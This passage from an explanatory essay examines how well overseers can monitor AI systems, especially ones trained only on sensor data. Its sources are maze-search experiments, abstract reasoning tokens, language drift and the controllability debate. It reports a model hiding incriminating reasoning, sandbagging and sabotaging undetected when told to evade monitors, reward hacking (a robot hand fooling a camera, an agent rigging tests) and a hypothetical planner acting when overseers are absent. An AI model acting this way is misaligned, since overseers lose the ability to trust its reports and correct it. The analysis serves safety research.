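The training method can matter as much as the data. Developers of forecasting models sometimes train on several steps at once, so that an error in the tenth predicted snapshot also adjusts how the model produced the previous nine. This can make long forecasts more accurate, but Sheffield and colleagues forbid sending error signals backwards through the snapshots. Two plant models could therefore produce similar logs even though one is rated at 1,656 and the other at 1.66 million. The difference in what people can understand would probably be much smaller than the difference in ratings, especially if training also compared the intermediate snapshots with real readings.

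Sheffield and colleagues discuss a simpler rule under which any point would count as a bottleneck if only a few bits pass through it, regardless of what they mean. They consider a sentence at a time acceptable and 10,000 tokens at a time worrying. One plant snapshot can carry about as much information as 130 Gemma tokens, or a medium-length paragraph. That falls between the two, so this rule doesn't clearly settle the matter either.

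Brown-Cohen and colleagues also suggest testing whether people understand a node by asking them to use it to answer questions about the computation. Testers set up cases in which they know some hidden fact and check whether a reader can recover it from the node. At the plant, engineers could collect histories that all lead to the same forecast, some with a drifting thermometer and others with a dirty condenser. They could then show a colleague only the generated snapshots and ask them to tell the two kinds apart.

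The colleague might do no better than chance. A sensor log is readable enough to justify restarting the count when checking what the model predicts, but the lower count that results could falsely reassure someone trying to understand why it made that prediction.

### Leaving narrow models out

In September 2026, Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* called on AI companies to report the opaque serial depth of their most capable models, including internal prototypes, and to let outsiders verify the figures. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has said less formally that the computation graph of the company's current frontier models, including GPT-6 Astra, is less than twice as deep as GPT-4's. Sheffield and colleagues note that Astra's chain of thought is nevertheless substantially harder to monitor than those of OpenAI's earlier models,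 for reasons that remain unclear.

The proposal covers only general-purpose models, meaning AIs that can do a variety of tasks such as mathematics, coding and writing. Sheffield and colleagues likewise advise companies to leave other models out of their depth tracking. They worry mainly about a model making a long hidden plan, such as one for starting an unauthorised deployment inside the company, and they don't find high depth particularly concerning in a model that wasn't trained for general reasoning. An image generator, for example, can have a very high opaque depth but only be able to make images.

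Under this advice, nobody would track the plant model or SensOFormer, which is reasonable for systems that forecast temperatures and fill gaps in telemetry. But the exemption depends on the models' limited abilities rather than on anyone's understanding of them, so it would no longer be justified if a sensor-trained model learned to plan across many kinds of situations. Such a model might also be easy to overlook, because people usually test mathematics, coding and writing in text.

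### A snapshot is not an explanation

Brown-Cohen and colleagues caution that a readable node shows only part of the computation's state at one moment and doesn't explain the algorithm that produced it. Levy and colleagues point out that many different computations can produce the same state.

Engels and colleagues asked DiffusionGemma to continue a Fibonacci-like sequence and replace any 3 in the units place with the word "Gold". In some runs, the model first wrote the 3, used it to work out later terms, and only then replaced it with "Gold", so the finished text doesn't show a digit the model used to reach its answer. The researchers could reconstruct the method because they had saved every draft and knew how the sequence worked.

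Language models often avoid this problem by imitating written human reasoning. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure doesn't capture this advantage and that other architectures could lose it without a large change in depth. The plant forecaster never had it. The forecaster uses its 1,656 steps to predict a row of readings, while a language model of the same size can use the same number of steps to write the next word of a reason.

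## Experiments with reasoning steps that do not come from human text

If the cooling-plant controller wrote notes in spare channels, their meaning would have to come from something other than human writing, such as a program whose records the model learned to copy, or whatever happened to increase the reward. Researchers have tried both sources, and in one set of experiments a computer could check every step the model wrote.

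### Learning from the records of a search program

In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained transformers to find paths through mazes on a 30 by 30 grid. The models had about 380 million parameters and a vocabulary of 944 tokens made for the task. They started from random parameters, so no human text had shaped them.

The training data came from A*, a standard search algorithm. A* keeps an open list of cells it has found but not yet explored, and a closed list of cells it has finished with. For each cell n it calculates

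f(n) = g(n) + h(n),

where g(n) is the number of steps from the start and h(n) is the number of steps to the goal if there were no walls in the way. It repeatedly takes the open cell with the smallest f, adds that cell's free neighbours to the open list and closes the cell, until it reaches the goal.

The researchers had A* print a line for each operation. For example, "create 4 7 c3 c5" means that the search has added cell (4, 7), which is three steps from the start and at least five from the goal, to its open list. Each training example consisted of a maze, the search record and the resulting path. At test time the model received only the maze and had to write its own search record before giving a path.

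The meaning of these tokens comes entirely from the rules of A* and is more exact than that of most English words, so a program can check whether a model uses them correctly. The checker replays the record line by line and keeps its own open and closed lists. It rejects the record at the first malformed line, the first step into a wall or to a cell that isn't adjacent, or the first attempt to close a cell that isn't on the open list. It also rejects a record that never reaches the goal or that leads to a different path from the one the model then gives. It doesn't require an efficient search or the shortest path, but the standard is still strict because records often run to thousands of tokens and one error invalidates the whole record.

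### Correct records and swapped records

Valmeekam and colleagues generated mazes in five ways. Three methods, Wilson's algorithm, Kruskal's algorithm and depth-first search, produce mazes without loops. The other two, the drunkard's walk and the method used for Searchformer, an earlier maze-solving model, produce cave-like layouts that can contain loops. They trained each model on 500,000 mazes of one type, either Wilson or Searchformer-style, and then tested it on 1,000 new mazes of each type.

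The researchers built a second version of each training set by shuffling the records. Each maze kept its correct path but came with the record of a search through some other maze, with a different start and goal. A third version, for the Wilson mazes, left out the records.

In the table below, the first number is the percentage of mazes the model solved, and the number in brackets is the percentage of those solutions whose record passed the check.

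| Trained on | Wilson | Kruskal | Depth-first | Drunkard's walk | Searchformer-style |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson mazes, answers only | 10 | 7 | 0 | under 1 | 0 |
| Wilson mazes, correct records | 80 (98) | 83 (97) | 54 (92) | 0 | 0 |
| Wilson mazes, swapped records | 83 (0) | 85 (0) | 53 (0) | 12 (0) | under 1 (0) |
| Searchformer-style mazes, correct records | 41 (89) | 45 (93) | 20 (85) | 62 (85) | 56 (81) |
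| Searchformer-style mazes, swapped records | 46 (0) | 51 (0) | 29 (0) | 95 (0) | 89 (0) |

Writing a record first helped greatly, since the model trained on answers alone solved only a tenth of the Wilson mazes. But the record didn't have to describe the maze being solved. Models trained on swapped records did about as well as those trained on matching records on loopless mazes, and far better on caves when they had trained on caves. A reader would have seen an orderly search of a different maze, followed by a correct path through the one the model was given. In the cave-trained pair, the model trained on swapped records was still better when the experiment was repeated with new starting weights, and a different shuffle of the records gave similar accuracy.

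Valmeekam and colleagues point out that an irrelevant record still has the right form and contains some general information about mazes, which may explain why it helps. They also mixed correct and swapped records in one training set, which lowered accuracy until the swapped share became large. They infer that a consistent pattern in the records matters more than a correct one. They tentatively suggest that intermediate tokens work like an addition to the prompt, making the right answer more likely whether or not a person can see why. The experiments don't show how much of the benefit comes from the extra tokens themselves and how much from practice on real searches.

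Malformed output may explain part of the swapped models' lead. Across all five types of maze, 31% of the outputs from the model trained on correct cave records failed the check because of a malformed line, against 4% for its swapped counterpart. Errors in the record do more harm to a model that depends on it. If that happened here, the correct-record models were making some use of what they wrote, and this partly explains their lower scores.

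### Where valid records stop being reliable

The correct-record models seem much better suited to monitoring. On the type of maze it was trained on, the Wilson model gave a valid record for nearly 98% of its correct answers, a high rate for such a strict test. A transformer trained without human text can evidently learn to write meaningful intermediate steps if it is given examples.

In a separate experiment, Valmeekam and colleagues trained a model on 50,000 Wilson mazes whose A* records were between 1,000 and 3,500 tokens long. It solved 68% of new mazes in that range, and 88% of those solutions had valid records. It solved 16% of mazes that needed 4,000 to 4,500 tokens, and only 52% of those solutions had valid records. An overseer would probably care most about unfamiliar problems like these, where almost half the correct answers came with a search that broke the rules.

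Korbak cites evidence that chains of thought become more faithful on harder tasks. This result seems to conflict with that evidence, but the two concern different kinds of difficulty. Korbak's argument is about tasks that a model can't do without writing out its steps. The longer mazes were hard because they lay outside the training range. The swapped models solved most Wilson mazes without a relevant record, so a network of this size had little need to write out its steps here.

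In 8% of all outputs from the Wilson model, across the five types, the record obeyed every rule of the search but the model then gave a different path from the one in the record. The checker can catch that mismatch, but when the two agree it can't show that the record caused the path, because a model could work out the path by some other means and still write a matching record.

The length of a record was also a poor guide to how hard the problem was. The researchers gave the Wilson model 100 grids with the start and goal in open space, which A* would solve almost immediately, and it solved five. In many cases it wrote until it ran past its limit of 32,000 tokens, which an observer might have mistaken for hard thinking about a hard problem.

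### Rewarding only the answer

In a later version of the same paper, Valmeekam and colleagues added reinforcement learning on 10,000 more mazes of the type each model had trained on. The method, group relative policy optimisation, samples several attempts at a problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

Accuracy rose almost everywhere after reinforcement learning. The Wilson model trained on correct records went from 80% to 90% on Wilson mazes, and its records stayed about 98% valid. The model trained on swapped records went from 83% to 99.5%, and none of its records became valid. *Position* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2026) describes validity after reinforcement learning as "very low", but this applies only to the models trained on swapped records.

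The cave-trained model with correct records is more worrying. After the training, it solved 89% of mazes of its own type, up from 56%, but the share of correct answers with a valid record fell from 81% to 43%. The share of all mazes it solved with a valid record, which is the product of these figures, fell from about 46% to 39%, so the whole improvement came from answers without a valid record. Fewer of its records had malformed lines, but the share that closed a cell missing from the open list, which A* doesn't allow, rose from 18% to 40%.

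Reinforcement learning preserved the validity of records in one model and reduced it in another, and Valmeekam and colleagues don't identify why. In models trained on a mixture of swapped and unswapped records, the effect seems to have depended on the starting point. With a quarter of the records swapped, validity on Wilson mazes rose from 85% to 92%. With three quarters swapped, it fell from 30% to 13%, even though accuracy rose from 60% to 91%.

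### How far the maze results carry over

Kambhampati and colleagues conclude that people should stop treating intermediate tokens as reasoning and should verify the final answer instead. They also report that, in question answering, models fine-tuned on incorrect intermediate steps outperformed models fine-tuned on correct ones. In one of their studies with human participants, DeepSeek-R1's long, meandering chains of thought were the best for training another model but the hardest for people to follow. In another, showing people a chain of thought or a summary of it made them more likely to accept wrong answers.

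The maze experiments don't support so strong a conclusion about language models. A strict test of the entire record is the right way to decide whether a model has learned A*, but a safety monitor has an easier job. GPT-4o needed only one incriminating sentence from the coding agent, even if the rest of the chain of thought was full of errors. Baker and colleagues' monitor caught many more cases of cheating when it could read the chain of thought, which would be hard to explain if the text had nothing to do with what the agent did. Valmeekam and colleagues claim only that intermediate tokens need not have a meaning people can interpret, and they acknowledge that the tokens sometimes do.

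Valmeekam and colleagues also got a different result when they tested a text-trained model. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 50,000 Wilson mazes with the search records written in structured English. Trained on correct records, it solved 99% of depth-first mazes, and all the records for its correct answers were valid. Trained on swapped records, it solved 77%, compared with 78% when trained on answers alone. The researchers call these results largely consistent with the earlier ones because the swapped model still did far better than the original Qwen model. But the surprising part of the original finding was that swapped records improved on answers alone, and here they did not. The researchers note that Qwen's earlier training may have included maze problems, in which case it only had to learn the answer format.

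The evidence from models trained without human text is more direct. It shows that an intermediate sequence can be useful to the model, readable to a person and false about the problem at the same time. However, it comes from small models on a single puzzle, with a notation that the researchers imposed. Better measurement partly makes up for these limits. Emmons and colleagues had to rely on another language model to grade a chain of thought in English, whereas a line that closes a cell the search never opened can be identified as an error without interpretation.

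The plant's engineers could copy the approach by training the controller on records from a conventional optimiser, a program that compares possible valve settings and logs the predicted cost of each. They could then replay the controller's records against a physical model of the plant. This would catch bad arithmetic and commands that don't follow from the record. It probably wouldn't catch a controller that exploited the badly placed sensor, because the optimiser's notation has entries for settings, temperatures and costs but no way to record that a sensor reads low. The checker might also have to take its temperatures from that same sensor, whereas the maze checker had the true maze to compare with.

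### New tokens trained from written reasoning

In *Thinking Without Words* (2026), Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo of IBM Research trained language models to reason in tokens that, unlike the entries in a search record, have no assigned meaning. They added 64 new tokens, labelled with letters, to an existing model's vocabulary and allowed it to write a sequence of up to 128 of them before an answer. They call this sequence an abstract chain of thought.

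New tokens start as random numbers inside the model, so at first they are useless to it. Ramji and colleagues therefore use a warm-up that begins with ordinary written reasoning:

1. The model receives a question, a written solution, a string of abstract tokens and the answer. While it predicts the answer, it can draw on the question and the abstract tokens, but not directly on the written solution. Anything useful in the solution has to pass through the activations at the abstract tokens.
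2. The researchers remove the written solution. The model generates abstract tokens from the question alone and trains on them together with the correct answer.

They repeat the two steps three times, each time with abstract strings from the improved model. They then use reinforcement learning, with another language model scoring the final responses.

With this method, Qwen3-8B scored 90.8% on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, using an average of 144 tokens per problem. After comparable training with written reasoning, the same model scored 92.6% but used 1,671 tokens. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, it scored 50.5% with the method, using 174 tokens, and 51.5% with written reasoning, using 1,382. Generating text takes time and computing, so a company could save a great deal of both with a small loss of accuracy.

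The meaning of the tokens is much less clear. Ramji and colleagues found that a few tokens account for most of the use, with the one labelled F well ahead. A few common words dominate human languages in a similar way, but uneven frequencies also occur in many systems that aren't languages. When the researchers shuffled the tokens before the model answered, its MATH-500 score dropped from 90.6% to 82.8%. They take this as evidence that the model combines tokens into larger expressions. The drop shows that the order matters, but it doesn't establish what F stands for, or whether F stands for the same thing in two different problems.

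A monitor would have little information to work with. Each token is one of 64, so it carries at most six bits, and a full chain carries at most 768 bits, about as much as 43 tokens of Gemma text. There is also no dictionary for the tokens. Sheffield and colleagues propose a rule under which every abstract token adds another pass through the network to the opaque serial depth. They also worry that a company could train an ordinary text model on the outputs of one that reasons opaquely. The text model would have a low depth under this rule but might inherit skills it couldn't easily have learned by itself, such as hiding messages in its chain of thought.

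Abstract chain of thought still depends on human text, because the models had already learned from text and the warm-up compressed written solutions into the new tokens. When Ramji and colleagues skipped the warm-up and used only reinforcement learning, Qwen3-8B scored 82.0% on MATH-500, slightly below its 82.4% before any of this training. They suggest that learning to use these tokens from reward alone would take far more data and computing. A cooling-plant controller with spare channels might therefore never find a good use for them, at least with modest training.

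### Codes that agents invent for themselves

Reward can nevertheless produce a working code in simpler settings, even when agents start with no language. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) reviews a 2018 experiment in which Mordatch and Abbeel trained several small recurrent networks together. The agents had only a few possible actions and earned rewards for reaching goals. They came to use a set of abstract symbols as a compositional code, in which the meaning of a message depends on the meanings of its parts.

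A 2020 study by Lazaridou and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train language models on games in which one agent must pick out what another is referring to. The agents kept using English words, but some of the words changed meaning during training, so a person who read them as ordinary English would have misread the messages.

A symbol was useful to these agents only if the other agent responded to it in the right way, so at least two networks had to share the code, and a researcher could compare what one agent sent with what the other did. When a lone controller writes notes to itself, the code only has to work for that network, and nothing pushes it towards the code a second controller learns. The engineers couldn't count on a dictionary for one controller's code working on the next, even if both had trained on the same logs.

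### Text-trained models under reinforcement learning

Human text doesn't guarantee that a chain of thought stays readable either. Sullivan and Koller put the problem in mathematical terms, for training that rewards only a correct final answer. If x is the prompt, z the chain of thought and y the correct answer, the model π earns on average its probability of reaching y,

π(y | x) = Σ π(y | x, z) π(z | x),

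where the sum runs over every possible chain of thought, readable or not. They prove that a model can drift arbitrarily far from human language under this reward without losing any of it, whereas training on a fixed set of written examples puts a limit on the drift. They also report experiments in which drift appeared when a task was new to the model, and in which separate runs from the same model and data drifted in different directions.

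A further theorem states that limiting drift always limits the achievable reward. This does not prove that readable reasoning must reduce performance, because the definition of drift covers the answer as well as the chain of thought. A model that wrote perfect English and never gave a wrong answer would count as having drifted infinitely far, because people sometimes give wrong answers. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the drift can come entirely from the answers, but reply that on problems people usually get wrong, a model that wrote typical human reasoning and then gave the right answer would have to be using the words in a new sense. That is true, but the model could instead write correct reasoning in plain English, using words in their ordinary sense, even though people rarely do so on such problems.

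Real models show some drift. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which learned its reasoning by reinforcement learning without a prior stage of curated examples, mixed English and Chinese, and a penalty for mixing made it more readable but slightly less capable. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model from February 2026, gives a count by the evaluation group Apollo Research in which 0.55% of the model's reasoning tokens were in a non-Latin script, compared with 0.016% for GPT-5. The share rose 34-fold but was still small, and the foreign words often made sense in their English sentences. Some fragments are stranger, such as "Ear illusions" in a chain of thought from GPT-5. Sullivan and Koller cite a 2025 study by Jose in which removing illegible passages considerably lowered performance, which suggests that the models were using them. Researchers still disagree about whether this drift normally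 results from reinforcement learning or is a fault of particular training runs.

A chain of thought can also become less useful to a monitor while remaining in English. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports this change between GPT-5.6 Sol and its successor, GPT-6 Astra. Astra has more control over what appears in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations, and sometimes complete sabotage tasks, without being detected. OpenAI found no sign of hidden messages in the text and thinks the risk may be largely confined to tasks that need little reasoning. It also found Astra less likely overall than Sol to violate safety and security restrictions.

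Astra's architecture complicates the comparison. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had used looped transformers, which pass information through the same layers more than once before producing a token. The safety experts it interviewed were alarmed mainly by the precedent, and didn't necessarily think the loops had made Astra itself harder to monitor. OpenAI's explanation concerns what Astra leaves out of its written reasoning, which a monitor can't read however well it understands English.

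## Which risks remain in a system that has never read human text

To keep incriminating information out of its chain of thought, a model such as Astra must recognize what a monitor would find incriminating. A model can learn this well from human writing, which is full of lies, excuses and accounts of how people got caught. A model trained only on a cooling plant's logs has not been trained on any such writing, so it is poorly equipped to deceive its overseers, though it also can't explain itself to them. If that ignorance made the model safe, its overseers could manage with much less than readable reasoning.

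### The case for leaving people out

In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), Kumar, then at DeepMind, and Garrabrant, at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue that researchers should put more effort into advanced AI that neither models what people want or approve of nor imitates how people think and behave. Christiano considered language-model agents unusually safe partly because they predict what a person would do, but Kumar and Garrabrant worry about what else a system could do with knowledge of people.

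Their main example is an AI system that designs a city's public transport. Its developers test it on made-up city data, and it produces sensible-looking plans with supporting figures and arguments. If the system knows about transport but not about people, a plan that looks good is fairly strong evidence of a good plan. But a system that has also learned what people approve of may have designed the plan to please the inspectors in ways that make it worse for passengers, so the inspection is no longer an independent check.

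Bayes' rule shows how much this can matter. Let g be the share of candidate plans that are good, a the chance that a good plan passes inspection, and b the chance that a bad one does. The probability that a plan which passed is good is

ag / (ag + b(1 − g)).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fifth of the plans are good and 90% of those pass inspection. If 10% of bad plans also pass, a plan that passed has a 69% chance of being good. If the system has learned to make bad plans look right, so that 60% of them pass, that chance falls to 27%, even though the inspectors are just as careful.

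Even in a system without human models, repeated inspection favours flaws that inspectors miss, because developers adjust the system and try again each time inspectors reject a flawed plan. Kumar and Garrabrant consider this pressure weaker than in a system that models humans, because it acts only between versions of the system and not throughout its search for a plan.

They also expect programming mistakes to do less harm in a system that knows little about people. If a developer accidentally reversed the sign of the objective, a system built to solve puzzles would avoid solving them, while one built to satisfy human preferences would work against those preferences. A good model of human psychology would help a system that had gone wrong predict which loopholes its overseers would miss. A system that models people in detail might also contain something like a person, with its own interests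 or aims, though they think the added risk of unwanted aims is small.

Kumar and Garrabrant don't regard their case as decisive. They acknowledge that a system without human models is hard to use well, because someone has to turn vague wishes into an exact task, and exact tasks tend to omit things people care about. Imitating human thought may also work better. Even an abstract puzzle carries some information about whoever set it, and a transport network is designed for people.

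### STEM AI

Hubinger's *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes STEM AI, a proposal to train a model only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics. Developers would also use transparency tools, which inspect a model's internals, to check that it wasn't thinking about anything outside those problems.

Hubinger has serious reservations about this approach. He expects that the best possible STEM problem-solver would probably have goals that put it in conflict with people, because some things, such as resources, are useful for almost any goal. The hope is that the transparency tools would prevent this in practice, and that the system's lack of human models would make this easier, since a system that represents agents may be more likely to become an agent itself.

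Restricting a model to reasoning about its assigned problems might not be enough, however, because the model could still create another model that reasons about more. Hubinger sees two possible remedies. Developers could try to rule out internal optimisation, in which the trained model itself searches for ways to reach a goal, or they could allow it but check that the model is myopic, meaning that its goal covers only the current step or task.

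He also doubts that STEM AI would help at the right moment. It might cure major diseases, but it couldn't help make other AI systems safe, because that work requires thinking about people. Its technology could make powerful AI easier to build without making that AI safer.

STEM AI therefore reduces the need for oversight without removing it. Its safety depends on somebody inspecting the model's internals, which the model wouldn't have learned to describe in words.

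### An argument about language models and other agents

In 2023 the AI researchers Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose published an essay, "AI is easy to control", which put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1%. They argued that developers have far more control over a neural network than anyone has over a child or a pet. Developers can read and change every weight, or parameter, choose what the network sees, and reset it after each experiment. They train it by gradient descent, which nudges each weight in the direction that improves the score. Pope and Belrose expected gradient descent to dismantle any circuitry devoted to a secret plan, because that circuitry could do something useful for the task instead.

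*AI is easy to control* also argues that human values would be easy to teach. It reasons that values shared by nearly everyone in a society "cannot be very complex", since children learn them within a few years (quoted in *Some quick thoughts on "AI is easy to control"*, a critical response). The original paper adds that an AI which learned morality first would want to help people keep it moral as it became more powerful.

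Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied that Pope and Belrose had taken the properties of language models as evidence about all future AI. He expected the most powerful systems to resemble brains more closely than language models do, choosing actions by reinforcement learning, planning with a learned model of the world, and changing their weights as they worked. Byrnes said the optimists would need a new argument for such systems, though he did not claim to have shown that they would be hard to control.

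Byrnes wrote that a person lying in bed can work out an important idea without any new input, so controlling what a system sees may not control what it thinks. He also wrote that a system that learns from everything it does is no longer quite the system its developers tested. His third example was that people can keep a secret desire for years without their brains erasing it. He guessed that this is because brains adjust desires with a cruder method than gradient descent.

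Belrose, speaking only for herself, denied that the case depended on language models. She argued that it holds wherever developers directly adjust a network's internals to get the behaviour they want, instead of relying only on outside rewards and punishments. She replied that tests can include a period of further learning, and that developers can interrupt a system's reasoning, return it to an earlier state or make it explain itself in human language. Byrnes still doubted that standard tests could cover systems that spend years learning new jobs in countless settings.

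### What the optimism takes from text

Belrose is right that much of the argument needs only a neural network and access to its weights. But one of her examples, making the system explain itself, also needs a language it shares with people. The table groups the reasons for optimism by what they require and applies them to the cooling-plant controller.

| Reason for optimism | What it requires | Cooling-plant controller |
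|---|---|---|
| The model learns human values early | Data in which people express their values | Missing |
| The model can judge proposed actions morally | The same | Missing |
| Developers can make the model explain its reasoning | A language shared with people | Missing |
| Developers can choose inputs, reset the model and repeat tests | Control over copies of the model and their inputs | Present in simulation, partly lost in a working plant |
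| Developers can correct the model through its weights | Access to the weights and a measurable objective | Present, but the objective comes from the sensors |

Pope's argument about evolution shows why the first row matters. According to a summary of his *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, evolution couldn't make our ancestors want to spread their genes for its own sake, because they had no concept of genetic fitness. It could only favor desires that usually led to that result, such as the desire for sex, and contraception later separated sex from reproduction. Pope thinks modern AI is in a better position because its training data includes human values directly. By the same reasoning, the cooling-plant controller is in our ancestors' position, because it has no concept of a comfortable building for training to reinforce, only readings that usually go with one.

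Access to the weights is still valuable, but two replies to the essay suggest it has limits. *Quick takes on "AI is easy to control"* points out that having the weights is far from understanding what they do. *Some quick thoughts on "AI is easy to control"* argues that gradient descent can't distinguish between two goals that lead to the same score. A system with an unrelated goal might score well because it expects a high score to serve that goal later, and gradient descent would make it better at scoring without correcting the goal.

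Pope thinks training favours short circuits because they fit into a network's layers in more ways than long ones, an argument that would apply to any deep network. He considers it unlikely that a network would first adopt an unrelated aim and then work out at each step how to hide it. If he is right, elaborate deception is less likely, but a preference for short circuits offers little protection against the controller's badly placed sensor. A very short circuit can connect low flow with a low temperature reading, and if closing the valve raises the score, gradient descent strengthens that connection.

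### A robot hand in front of a camera

Researchers have seen a system mislead its overseers without using language. In OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a joint project with DeepMind, people trained simulated robots by comparing video clips of their behaviour. The robot began with random movements, and from time to time a person watched two clips and chose the one that came closer to the goal. The program fitted a reward function to these choices, trained the robot to earn more of that reward, and then showed people the pairs of clips whose ranking was most uncertain.

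One robot was supposed to grasp objects. It learned instead to place its hand between the camera and the object, which made it look as if it were holding the object.

The robot didn't need to understand cameras or people for this to happen. Write s for what the robot really does, h(s) for what the camera shows and r for the reward. Since the judges see only the video, the reward is r(h(s)). If s₁ is a real grasp and s₂ a hand hovering in the line of sight, and the two look alike, then

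h(s₁) = h(s₂), so r(h(s₁)) = r(h(s₂)).

Training can't favour the real grasp, so the behaviour that is easier to find has the advantage. Suppose one random attempt in 1,000 grasps the object, while one in 50 happens to leave the hand between the camera and the object. In 10,000 attempts, there would be 10 real grasps and 200 false ones. If the judges preferred both to an obvious miss, training would reinforce the false grasp twenty times as often. These frequencies are invented, but the example shows how the camera angle and repeated selection can produce a deceptive result without any intent to deceive.

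The judges also gave the system very little information about themselves. In another task from the same project, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons. Each comparison carries at most one bit, so together they carry at most about as much information as 50 Gemma tokens can, far too little to contain a useful theory of human psychology.

The example still supports Kumar and Garrabrant on one point, because the fitted reward function was a simple model of human approval and the robot came to satisfy that model at the expense of the task. But it doesn't support the hope that removing people from training would solve the problem. If h(s) is a thermometer reading and a formula computes the reward from it, the equations stay the same. A controller can exploit the thermometer as the robot exploited the camera, with no human judgement involved.

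OpenAI dealt with the false grasp by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge. The lines changed h so that the two behaviours no longer looked alike. This worked because the researchers had noticed the trick and because most people know what a real grasp involves. An engineer looking at 200 channels of plant data might not know which measurement was missing.

### Forecasters, controllers and planners

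Among systems trained without human text, the remaining risks depend mainly on what a system can do with its predictions.

A pure forecaster can be wrong, especially in conditions its training data didn't cover. When SensOFormer filled gaps in accelerator readings from 2025, its average error was about four times its error on data from the years it had trained on. A forecaster can also correctly predict what a faulty thermometer will read and still be wrong about the water's temperature. To catch such problems, overseers need to know how accurate the forecasts have been, whether present conditions resemble past ones and whether the instruments work, but they have less need to search for motives.

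A more speculative worry about forecasters, which Hubinger cites from Christiano, is that a perfect predictor might contain deceptive optimisation. Roughly, if the predictor considers every process that could have produced its data, some of those processes might include agents that predict well for a while to gain influence. Hubinger stresses that this concerns an ideal predictor that no computer can run, and that realistic approximations may be harmless. The argument gives little reason to suspect deception in a 300-million-parameter model of plant temperatures.

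A forecaster can easily become part of a system that acts. Engineers might ask it to compare a thousand valve schedules and then use the one with the best predicted score. The forecaster and the search would together act as a controller, and the search would tend to pick schedules for which the forecast was too optimistic. Hubinger doubts that prediction and action are cleanly separated even inside a model, because a model that can answer "what is the best action here?" probably has to run some kind of optimisation.

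Controllers add the risk of exploiting the instruments that determine their reward. The robot hand showed the same mechanism, but in a simulation with human judges. The coding agent that rigged its tests did too, but it had learned from text. The cooling plant with the badly placed sensor is an invented example, so the claim that a controller trained only on plant data would exploit the sensor is a prediction based on those two cases. The prediction is fairly safe because the exploit doesn't require a long plan, knowledge of people or a hidden aim. Overseers would have to detect a difference between the readings and the plant's actual state, which the controller's own data may not show.

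A general planner would choose actions across many kinds of situations and look far enough ahead to account for its overseers' responses. The danger from such a planner trained only on sensor data is conjectural. SensOFormer fills gaps in telemetry and NOAA's OCELOT predicts weather observations, but neither chooses actions.

Such a planner could still learn about people, because they leave traces in measurements. Wearable-health data are an extreme case. SensorFM learned from the body signals of five million people without reading any text, and a planner trained on similar data could learn when people sleep and how they react to stress. The cooling plant's log contains fainter traces. Demand rises when the building fills up, and sometimes an engineer overrides the controller, so a valve moves without a command from it.

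Suppose an engineer intervenes within five minutes of an odd reading on weekdays but takes forty minutes on Sunday nights. A planner could learn this the way it learns how slowly a large tank cools. If overrides reduced its reward, it might reserve its riskiest pump-saving schedules for Sunday nights. An engineer who noticed would probably conclude that the planner had waited until nobody was watching, even though nothing in its training had taught it what an engineer is.

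Kumar and Garrabrant's argument still partly applies to this planner. The planner couldn't write a persuasive email or invent an excuse, and it would know little about what its overseers believed. It would also have no way to talk to them, which rules out much of the manipulation that people fear from language models. But it could learn when they respond and which readings prompt them to act. If the engineers always tested it on weekday mornings, it could learn that schedule too, and the results would be weak evidence of how it behaved at other times.

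## Oversight from forecasts, test records and enforced limits

Engineers can oversee a system without access to its reasoning. They can compare its forecasts with what happened later, inspect the futures it predicts, watch what it does, count its failures, and block commands that would take the plant past a limit. These methods work even on a model that was never trained on human text. Weather researchers have compared learned models' forecasts with outcomes on a very large scale, and their results show that good average accuracy reveals little about accuracy in rare conditions.

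### Scoring forecasts against the weather that followed

A learned weather model predicts temperature, wind and other quantities for every cell of a grid that covers the globe. Once the forecast time has passed, researchers compare the prediction with an analysis, an estimate of the actual weather that forecasting centres make by combining observations with a physical model. The usual measure of error is the root mean square error,

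RMSE = √( Σ wᵢ(x̂ᵢ − xᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ ),

where x̂ᵢ is the forecast for case i, xᵢ is the value in the analysis, and wᵢ is a weight for the area of the grid cell.

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, compared three learned models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi, with HRES, a physics-based model run by the European weather centre ECMWF. Over land in 2020, the learned models mostly had smaller errors. The researchers then looked only at cases that broke the local record for that calendar month, set between 1979 and 2017, roughly the learned models' training period. There were 162,751 cases of record heat, 32,991 of record cold and 53,345 of record wind. HRES was more accurate in these cases at almost every lead time (the time between a forecast and the weather it predicts).

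The learned models' errors grew almost linearly with the margin by which the weather broke the record. In the University of Geneva's *AI falls short in predicting weather extremes*, Zhang explained that such models tend to stay within the range of their training data, "as if they had an implicit ceiling". The learned models also tended to fail on the same events, perhaps because they were trained on the same data. A second model trained on the cooling plant's logs might therefore be a poor check on the first, which was trained on the same logs.

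### Misses and false alarms

Other researchers dispute how much of this result reflects a weakness in the models. If a test includes only days on which a record fell, a model that forecasts records too often has an advantage, because the test leaves out its false alarms. Statisticians call this the forecaster's dilemma. To address it, Zhang and colleagues ran a further test on cases in which both HRES and a version of GraphCast had forecast a record, and HRES still did better.

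A second objection is that a model trained to minimise squared error does best by forecasting the average of the possible outcomes, so it can miss extremes. Suppose tomorrow has an 80% chance of reaching 36 degrees and a 20% chance of reaching 42, and the local record is 40. A model that had these odds exactly right would still forecast the average, 37.2 degrees. Whenever the temperature reached 42, it would miss the record and be 4.8 degrees too low.

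Biegert, Zhang (who also led the earlier study) and colleagues counted both kinds of error for 2022 in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026). In the table, "missed" is the percentage of actual records that the model failed to forecast, and "false" is the percentage of its forecast records that did not occur.

| Model | Heat: missed | Heat: false | Wind: missed | Wind: false |
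|---|---|---|---|---|
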